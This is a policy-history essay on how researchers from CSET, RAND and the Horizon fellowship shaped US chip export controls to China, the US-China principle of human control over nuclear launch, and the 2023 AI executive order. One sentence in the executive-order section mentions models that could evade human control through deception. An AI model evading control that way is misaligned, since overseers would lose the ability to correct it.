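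Saif Khan developed the idea into a sequence of decisions the following January in a CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). He recommended first denying Chinese factories the tools, materials and software for advanced production. If that failed or was politically impossible, governments could restrict the software and intellectual property that Chinese companies used to design chips. If either approach kept China dependent on imported chips, governments could then decide which Chinese buyers got advanced ones.

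Khan also compared possible limits on sales of chipmaking tools to China. The strictest, at 45 nm, would have put $9.6 billion of projected 2021 sales at risk, and China already had many machines of that class. A 16 nm limit would have put only $1.1 billion at risk, and chips made with tools it didn't cover would still cost about five times as much as 5 nm chips for the same computing. Khan thought a limit at 28 nm or 16 nm would remain effective longer than one at 45 nm.

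The brief also included a short proposal on AI governance. Governments would track sales of the chips used to train leading AI systems and, if necessary, cut off anyone building AI unsafely or for military use. Khan also wanted cloud companies to vet their largest customers, because a Chinese buyer could set up a shell company in the United States and rent computing power without importing any chips.

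### Into the White House

Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, had made a related argument in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, that American policy paid too much attention to data and too little to computing power. Research that year on "scaling laws" had shown that AI models improved predictably as developers used more computing power to train them. In ChinaTalk's late-2025 interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled arriving in 2021 with a small group who shared this conviction, including Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

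Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Fox News lists three titles for him: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security in the White House science office.

Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks for posts they find hard to fill. Buchanan took leave from a Georgetown professorship, but the university kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. The Washington Examiner obtained the records through a freedom-of-information request and reported on them in April 2026. Georgetown did not direct his work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden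 and the senior White House staff".

The federal government, not CSET's donors, therefore paid for Buchanan's post, although critics such as Senator Ted Cruz still saw a conflict of interest in hiring from donor-funded institutions. Under the arrangement, a professor had an official's access to a decision and kept a university job to return to.

Matheny had been recommending this kind of move for years. In 2017, while directing IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, he spoke to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He told them they could accomplish a great deal in two or five years in government, without spending a whole career there (Matheny, 2017). He said that even "fairly junior" staff in the White House budget office and on the congressional committees that approve spending influenced very large decisions.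 He calculated that a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision was worth $1 billion in expectation.

The calculation overstates the staff member's contribution by counting the whole sum. If a change made the $10 billion 5% more useful, a 10% chance of securing that change would be worth $50 million, which is still a lot for one junior post.

Matheny also advised the audience to move between government, industry, universities and non-profits, and to study the biographies of people whose jobs they wanted. He said think tanks and contractors offered influence from outside government. The chip controls are a good example of moving between sectors, but they provide little evidence about the advice on junior posts, because Matheny was among the president's senior technology advisers and the group could take its case to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser.

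The group needed Sullivan because it could not issue a rule itself. Buchanan said that Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most of the White House. The proposal then had to get through the other agencies. At one meeting someone told Buchanan that the professor had worked out the theory, but the government's work was practice. A decision did not come until the autumn of 2022, after Matheny had left.

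The group knew what was coming long before the companies did. In late August the government told Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips, that they would need licences for some of their sales to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. The full rule followed about six weeks later. The breadth of the controls still surprised Nvidia, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The government took public comments only after the rule was in force.

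### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, set two thresholds for chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of them:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting certain memory chips. This matters because developers train large AI models on many chips working together.
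- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

Officials would start from a strong presumption against granting most licence applications, and refuse any that did not overcome it. The rule also covered chips made outside the United States if their makers used certain American technology or software. Separate restrictions covered parts for Chinese supercomputers. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet.

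The limits for chip factories depended on what they produced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds as 16 or 14 nm and below for processors with modern transistor designs, 18 nm and below for working memory (DRAM), and 128 layers or more for storage memory (NAND). Exporters needed a licence to send such a factory any item covered by US export rules for use in making chips. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help the factory make these chips.

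The table compares the rule with the advice in Khan's two papers.

| Question | Advice in 2020–21 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for Chinese-owned factories | Presume denial | Presume denial |
| Limit for processors | 45 nm at the boldest; 28 or 16 nm more sustainable | 16 or 14 nm |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt existing ones, with conditions | Decide case by case |
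| Allies | Act together or not at all | Consult allies, then act alone |
| Advanced chips | Sell for civilian use; refuse the military, state bodies and rights abusers | Presume denial for buyers throughout China |
| Chips made abroad | Reach them through US law only for major risks, if allies will not cooperate | Reach them from the start |
| Rented computing power | Vet large purchases | No provision |

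The rule's controls on factories closely followed Khan's recommendations. The limit for processors matched one of the thresholds Khan had thought sustainable. Officials also adopted the presumption of denial, which Khan had considered essential because case-by-case review usually ended in approval.

The rule's controls on chips went well beyond Khan's advice. Khan had warned that broad controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry, and wanted ordinary Chinese businesses to remain customers. The rule did not restrict most chips, but above its thresholds it restricted sales to Chinese internet companies in much the same way as sales to weapons laboratories.

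Buchanan's view of computing power probably explains much of this difference. If computing power largely determines how capable an AI system is, a civilian company's chips matter too, because the army may use the models built with them. The bureau made a similar point when it explained its limits on American staff. It said China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell what a product was for. That reasoning makes a civilian exemption hard to justify. CNAS (2023) still defended the older view three months after the rule, arguing that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on its technology and deny access when necessary.

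Acting alone was also risky. According to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*, Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said national security required the rule then, although talks with allies were unfinished. Khan had predicted that customers would turn to foreign suppliers if the United States moved first. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan replied that a more aggressive option would have been to ban foreign-made tools under American law, as the rule did for chips, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese.

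### Would officials have acted anyway?

Some further tightening of export controls was very likely in 2022, whoever worked at the White House, because American officials had been restricting Chinese technology companies since well before 2021. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how the first Trump administration imposed export restrictions on Huawei and other companies. In 2020 that administration required licences for chips made for Huawei anywhere in the world with American equipment, a legal method that the October 2022 rule extended. The Dutch government had declined in 2019 to renew ASML's licence to send its most advanced machines to China. The 28 Chinese organisations for which the October rule tightened restrictions had all been on the Commerce Department's list of restricted buyers since 2021 or earlier.

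But the earlier measures mostly targeted named organisations, and new organisations could appear under other names. The October rule set technical limits for all of China. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, reported that the rule resembled the action against Huawei but was far wider. She also reported that observers had seen the Trump administration's approach as aggressive but scattershot. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the rule the most expansive export control action in decades.

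Without the CSET group, the United States would most likely have added more companies to its banned list, then adopted a broad rule once ChatGPT had made AI a concern for every ministry. It is less likely that it would have left chip sales to China alone. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the month after the controls. The researchers probably brought the broad rule forward, perhaps by a year or so, and made computing power its central measure.

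The evidence for even this much is incomplete. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, described Sullivan as an architect of the controls, while the news site Semafor, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, called Buchanan "one of the key architects". Buchanan has an obvious interest in the story, but his account is more believable because he credits colleagues generously and lists things the group did not get in 2022. The records released in 2026 show who hired and paid Buchanan, but not who chose the figure of 4,800, which dated drafts would help to settle.

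Selection makes the researchers' influence hard to judge here too. A White House that appoints CSET's director to a senior technology post is already interested in CSET's publications. Buchanan also stressed that the policy made sense without any belief in human-level AI, because the same chips help with nuclear weapons design and codebreaking. This made it easier to persuade officials who did not share the group's expectations about AI, but those officials also had their own reasons to agree.

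### The controls after 2022

The chip thresholds had a gap that lasted a year. The controls covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could slow the connections between chips, keep most of the computing power and go on selling to China, as it did with the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, according to CSIS (2025). The bureau's revised rule that month, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took account of performance density, or how much processing a chip does for its size. Buchanan said the group would have chosen that measure in 2022 if it could do the work again. The officials' expertise in AI had helped them choose the right thing to regulate, but the companies they were regulating knew far more about designing chips.

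The bureau tightened the rules on chips and tools again in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on, about two years later than Buchanan would have liked.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It extended chip licensing to most of the world and added controls on the weights (trained parameters) of some advanced AI models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule later that year but left the 2022 controls on China in place. The Washington Examiner appears to confuse the two when it reports that the administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports.

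Under Trump, Nvidia found a more direct way to influence the controls. Its lobbyists had struggled in Washington, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began making deals with the president in person, The Wire China reported in September 2025. The same month, *Hard Then, Harder Now* described early signs that the administration was expanding the controls. By June 2026, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) described a reversal on AI chips and attributed it to alarm over China's restrictions on rare earth exports. The framework the researchers helped create had survived a change of president, but how strictly officials applied it now depended partly on personal access to him.

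## Human control of nuclear launch: a commission and unofficial talks with China

While American officials were restricting China's access to advanced chips, a small group of former officials and academics was meeting Chinese counterparts to look for limits on military AI that both countries might accept. One such limit is that a person, not an AI system, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An American commission recommended this in 2021, and the two countries' presidents endorsed it in 2024.

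If a machine could order a launch, a false alarm or software fault might start a nuclear war before anyone could check it. AI could also be dangerous when people keep the final decision. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reports that in 2020 arms control experts warned the commission that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, battles could move faster than people could follow and lead to early, unintended nuclear use.

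### The commission and the Pentagon

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the 2019 defence authorization act and asked it how the United States could keep its technological lead. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and judged the Pentagon's existing procedures good enough to field such weapons safely.

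The NSCAI commissioners were closer to the arms controllers on nuclear weapons. The first recommendation in their report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* was that the United States publicly affirm "existing U.S. policy that only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear ...". They wanted the affirmation included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear strategy, and wanted Russia and China to make the same commitment.

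The commissioners compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma. Each country is safer if nobody automates launch decisions, but a country that suspects its rival of doing so may feel it has to follow. Nobody could verify a pledge not to automate, but it might reduce the suspicion. The commissioners conceded that a pledge would not stop leaders who automate because they trust machines more than their own officers to carry out an order. They also wanted AI to help with early warning, for instance by combining data from several sensors to catch false alarms.

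Outside groups had asked for much of this. In September 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence urged the commission to require human oversight of AI that controls highly destructive weapons, "nuclear in particular" (*Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*, 2020). They also wanted frequent talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies. On 24 November, the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, arranged a meeting between its experts and representatives of the commission. The commission published its draft report in early January, so it could probably still change the text when they met. Klare, writing in the association's own magazine, reported that all the experts' recommendations went into the final report "in one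 form or another".

That shows the experts had access and the commission adopted the principle, but the case that they influenced the commission is weak. The commissioners presented the principle as existing policy and cited a Pentagon handbook, under which any use of nuclear weapons needs the president's explicit authorization. Even without the experts, they would have been unlikely to recommend the opposite.

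There is stronger evidence that the commission influenced the Pentagon, because it asked for a particular statement in a particular document. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" at every critical step of a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. But it worded its promise differently from the commission, which had written only about the authorization. The Pentagon's sentence covers the steps that inform the president and those that carry out an order. It also appears in a passage about accidental and unauthorized launches and does not mention AI. Officials may have been acting on the recommendation or describing safeguards they already had.

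### An attempt to make it law

A later administration can rewrite a posture review. In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues tried to make the principle harder to drop by introducing the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. The bill would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for one. It took its definition of an autonomous weapons system from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

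The bill's findings cite the commission, the posture review and a February 2023 State Department declaration that asked other countries to accept nearly the same wording as the review. They also quote a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's law clinic. These campaigners had very little influence on the Pentagon, but the legislators they reached already shared their worries.

A bipartisan group introduced the measure in the House, and Markey also offered its content as an amendment, Fox News reported. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). However, Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Markey's bill may have made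 the idea familiar in Congress, but by then the defence bill's drafters could have taken it directly from the Pentagon's review.

### How unofficial talks work

Persuading China was harder. The commission noted that Beijing had resisted a regular official dialogue on strategic weapons for nearly a decade. The 2022 posture review also reported little progress.

Diplomats call official talks Track 1. Track 2 talks are between former officials and experts who hold no government post, and Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and outsiders. Track 2 participants can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in such talks, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results and can adopt some of the ideas or walk away. He added that serving officials don't have time for 100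 hours of dialogue or 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on people outside government who do.

The commission pointed out that Chinese experts had taken an active part in several unofficial "Track 2" dialogues on military AI over the previous year, and thought this might mean that Beijing wanted official talks.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run one of these dialogues since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the work.

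At a webinar in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), several participants described the talks. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under President Biden. The team also included Chris Meserole, an AI safety specialist who helped found the dialogue and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said China had a pool of nearly 30 experts, who contributed even when they could not attend.

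The two teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds of talks, they exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos were among the most useful things they did. If each military believes the other doesn't understand the technology's faults, both have an excuse to rush systems into service, and a written account of those faults weakens that excuse.

Schneider began with simple written scenarios about accidents, some involving nuclear weapons, and deliberately left out which country was responsible. Later, mixed teams of Americans and Chinese played war games in which a mistake by an AI-enabled system threatened to widen a conventional war. Each side also revealed what it feared most through the scenarios it proposed.

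The teams then compiled a glossary, which they published in August 2024. They compared how each government's agencies used terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", so that negotiators would know when they meant different things by the same word. They did not try to agree on common definitions. Xiao said the teams were encouraged by the five official nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work.

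Participants are much vaguer about how they brief their governments. Edelman says the aim is to "inform or educate" officials where appropriate. Kahl would have known whom to call at the Pentagon, but the public accounts do not describe particular briefings or what officials did with them.

### The statement in Lima

The idea of a joint pledge was circulating a year before the presidents made one. Shortly before Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they were about to promise a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The Breaking Defense article also quoted the China specialist Bonnie Glaser, who said the White House wanted to discuss limiting AI's role in nuclear command. The leaders agreed only to start an official dialogue on AI.

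The two sides held that dialogue once, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former US official who now directs Brookings' China centre, called the meeting "shambolic" because they arrived with different expectations. Observers did not believe the meeting touched on nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Separate official talks on nuclear arms had stalled too.

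The unofficial teams had made more progress. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that they shared an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. The White House said that Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point. This was China's first such statement, according to APR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

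### Did the unofficial talks bring it about?

Participants in the dialogue think they contributed to the decision. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of discussion laid the groundwork for it. At the webinar, Kahl said more cautiously that the teams had agreed on the principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, a funder, went further and traced the agreement to the glossary.

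The dates do not fit Forrest's version. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled that the statement took more than a year to negotiate (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*), so the governments must have begun by about November 2023, nine months before the glossary came out. The broader claim, that the dialogue helped the governments reach agreement, is harder to check because Brookings did not say when the two teams first agreed on the principle.

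The American commitment can be explained without the Track 2 talks. The commission had recommended in 2021 that the government seek this commitment from China, and the Pentagon had adopted the principle for its own forces in 2022. If the talks made a difference, it was probably in Beijing. Sullivan writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and they may have found this one easier to accept once their own experts had discussed it for years. But the experts may also have felt free to agree because they knew their government had no objection. A Chinese official's account of the decision could settle the matter, but none has appeared. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but does not credit them with the statement, though as a former negotiator he has some reason to emphasise the official negotiations.

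There may also have been little to influence. A head of state has an obvious interest in keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons, and few generals would want to give it to software. One person quoted by Breaking Defense thought that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree. Neither country had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's statement on AI and nuclear* pointed out within days that the statement was not binding.

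Sullivan replies that it is never easy to agree with China on security. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would be publicly separating itself from Moscow by accepting it. Accepting the language had a real diplomatic downside for China, but it is not evidence that China changed how it runs its nuclear forces.

The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice on which a president would base it. A leader with a few minutes to respond could keep full formal control and still depend on an AI system's warning that missiles were on their way. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and the commission had itself wanted AI in early warning. Sun proposes that the two countries go through those command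 systems step by step and agree where to draw red lines.

The dialogue probably made it a little easier for China to agree, and may have saved the negotiators some time. The principle came from existing American policy, and the White House's willingness to spend a year on one sentence probably mattered more than the dialogue.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two governments then held no official talks on AI for two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. Sun saw an opening in Trump's wish to be known as a peace president, and proposed extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems.

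Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first wording would cover a single drone strike, but the last might only require a person to approve the start of a campaign.

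Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" at a press conference. The White House did not respond when the Epoch Times asked for details of the agreement (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

China's version was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sentence does not mention the military, and Xi had said almost the same thing about AI in general at a Shanghai conference in July, so Xinhua's report does not confirm that Xi accepted a new limit on weapons.

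The leaders did publish a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. It said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Ronald Reagan used in 1984, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. Its other points concerned UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. None concerned AI, as the summary by Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, also shows. Russia's earlier opposition may explain why a declaration about nuclear war omitted the Lima principle, but it would not have stopped Trump and Xi from issuing their own statement.

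Neither government appears to have published the agreement Bessent described, so the Lima sentence remains the two countries' firmest joint commitment on military AI. The Pentagon would be responsible for applying Bessent's broader version, and in April it had approved targeting principles in which it foresees completely autonomous systems. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the US military adopts AI, but neither has passed.

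## RAND, the Horizon fellowship and the 2023 US executive order on AI

Jason Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and then became head of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that has worked for the US government for 75 years. Jeff Alstott, who had also worked on technology and national security at the White House, became a senior scientist at RAND. In 2023 RAND researchers helped officials draft Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October and which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. Meanwhile, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a younger non-profit, was paying technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. RAND and Horizon both received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also funded CSET, and critics came to treat them as parts of one operation.

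### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, as reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), set reporting rules for companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for amateurs to build a biological weapon, or by evading human control through deception. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

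Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for ability. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because such models need far less computing than chatbots and might still help someone design a pathogen. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and 10^23 in about 17 minutes.

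Section 4.4 of the executive order dealt with companies that make custom DNA. The White House science office had to set up a framework for screening purchases and customers, and agencies that fund life-science research had to require their grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed it.

These sections required a company whose tests went badly to report the results, but they did not let the government stop the model's release.

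### RAND's part in the drafting

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Alstott put six proposals to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He suggested requiring owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips to report them. He also proposed requiring developers to protect their models against theft from a threshold of 10^26 operations, several times more than anyone had yet used. Two others concerned customer checks and screening for DNA suppliers.

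Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's proposals. The order covered most of his subjects and used one of his numbers, but it weakened what he had asked for. Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine frontier models, and possibly to have unsafe ones held back, while the order only required companies to report their own tests. He wanted mandatory security measures, but the order only required companies to describe any they had. He also wanted cloud providers to check anyone running a very large computation, and the order told the Commerce Department to propose rules about foreign customers.

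That spring, RAND's researchers had wanted more than the order later included. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Alstott had emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. The order contained no licensing system, which a president would have struggled to create without Congress.

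RAND has confirmed that it helped with the order, but not how much of the text it wrote. In December 2023 Politico, relying on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, reported that RAND had played a major role. According to Freeman's (2023) summary of the article for Newsmax, RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, acknowledged that its staff had helped draft the reporting requirements and other parts of the order.

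Politico also reported that Alstott and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz quoted this in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, and complained that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it.

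These accounts do not really conflict, since an initial recommendation can be a page of draft text. Only dated drafts could show how much of that text officials kept. Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND and the White House may already have been exchanging drafts by mid-September, so Alstott could have been repeating a number that officials had chosen. The testimony does not mention the biological threshold, and the public record does not show who proposed it.

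Some White House officials, including Ben Buchanan, already saw computing power as central to AI policy and would probably have tied a reporting rule to it without RAND's help. RAND more likely influenced the details and saved some time for a small staff drafting an order that set more than 100 tasks for agencies.

### "Next week"

At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny could tell his staff which week to expect the order, whereas an outsider could have guessed only that it would come before Britain's AI safety summit at the start of November, which Vice President Kamala Harris attended.

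RAND's main advantage was that its researchers knew officials were drafting section 4 and could send them wording while the text could still be changed. Knowing the signing date would not have helped anyone change the order, because an order is close to final a week before it is signed. Advance notice still had some use, since the order gave agencies deadlines of 90 to 270 days for much of the follow-up work, and an organisation that knew what was coming could have people ready to help.

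### How the Horizon fellowship works

RAND's researchers advised officials from outside government, while Horizon places specialists temporarily in government or at a think tank. Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to start the programme in 2022. Good Ventures, another charity of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes how the fellowship selects and trains its 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, give references and do a short paid work test. They do not need policy experience. Successful applicants train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.

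Horizon fellows look for a host in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers. Fellows usually start work in the summer.

Horizon pays a base salary of $130,000 to fellows, who typically have a doctorate or at least three years' experience. Junior fellows get $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. A new senior grade, for people with about twelve years' experience, pays $190,000 or more. All fellows get another $17,000 in place of benefits. Junior fellows serve six months and the others a year, with the possibility of a second term.

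The host organisation directs and supervises each fellow's work. Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. It gave examples such as auditing AI tools for equity and studying biotechnology research in Russia.

The fellowship gives a congressional office a legislative subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff described. The office gets a year of a specialist's work, worth around $150,000, without paying for it, and someone hired for their knowledge of AI will mostly work on AI.

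The programme has grown quickly. Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows in October 2023. By early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022. It was training and placing another 35 that year, its largest cohort. These are running totals, so they do not show how many fellows started in each earlier year. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the White House, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

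More than 90% of former Horizon fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to Binghamton University. TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists in Congress, had placed 130 fellows by late 2025, of whom 30 had become full-time congressional staff and five more were about to (TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025)). The two figures are not directly comparable, because Horizon's also includes jobs at think tanks and agencies.

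Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that all the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors and interviewed only a few fellows, and many fellows might have gone into policy anyway, since people who apply for such a programme are usually already interested in policy. But the claim is believable, because government hiring is slow and hard for newcomers to navigate.

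### The fellow in Senator Banks's office

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, hosted a Horizon fellow in 2025. While the fellow was there, Banks's office and that of the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren drafted letters raising concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China, the Washington Examiner reported. In August Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act. On 2 September he and Warren submitted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2025).

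The amendment would have required companies to get a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds, and given American customers 15 days to decide whether to buy them first, according to MeriTalk. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure (Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*). The Senate kept it and passed the defence bill 77–20, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

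It is not publicly known whether the fellow drafted the bill, checked its technical thresholds or worked on something else. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the legislation, but the office did not respond.

Banks also had his own reasons to introduce it. He is a well-known critic of China and sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) reported that he was still telling audiences in March 2026 that Congress must pass the bill. If the fellow made a difference, it was probably to the quality or speed of the drafting.

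Anthropic, the AI company most often linked to Horizon's donors, did not need a fellow to reach the sponsors either. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Republicans on the Banking Committee and then met privately with Warren, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

The bill may have had some effect after its defeat. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said that the Commerce Department had incorporated much of it into its rule on Nvidia's H200 chips (Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026)). In late April Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act (Senate Banking Committee (2026)).

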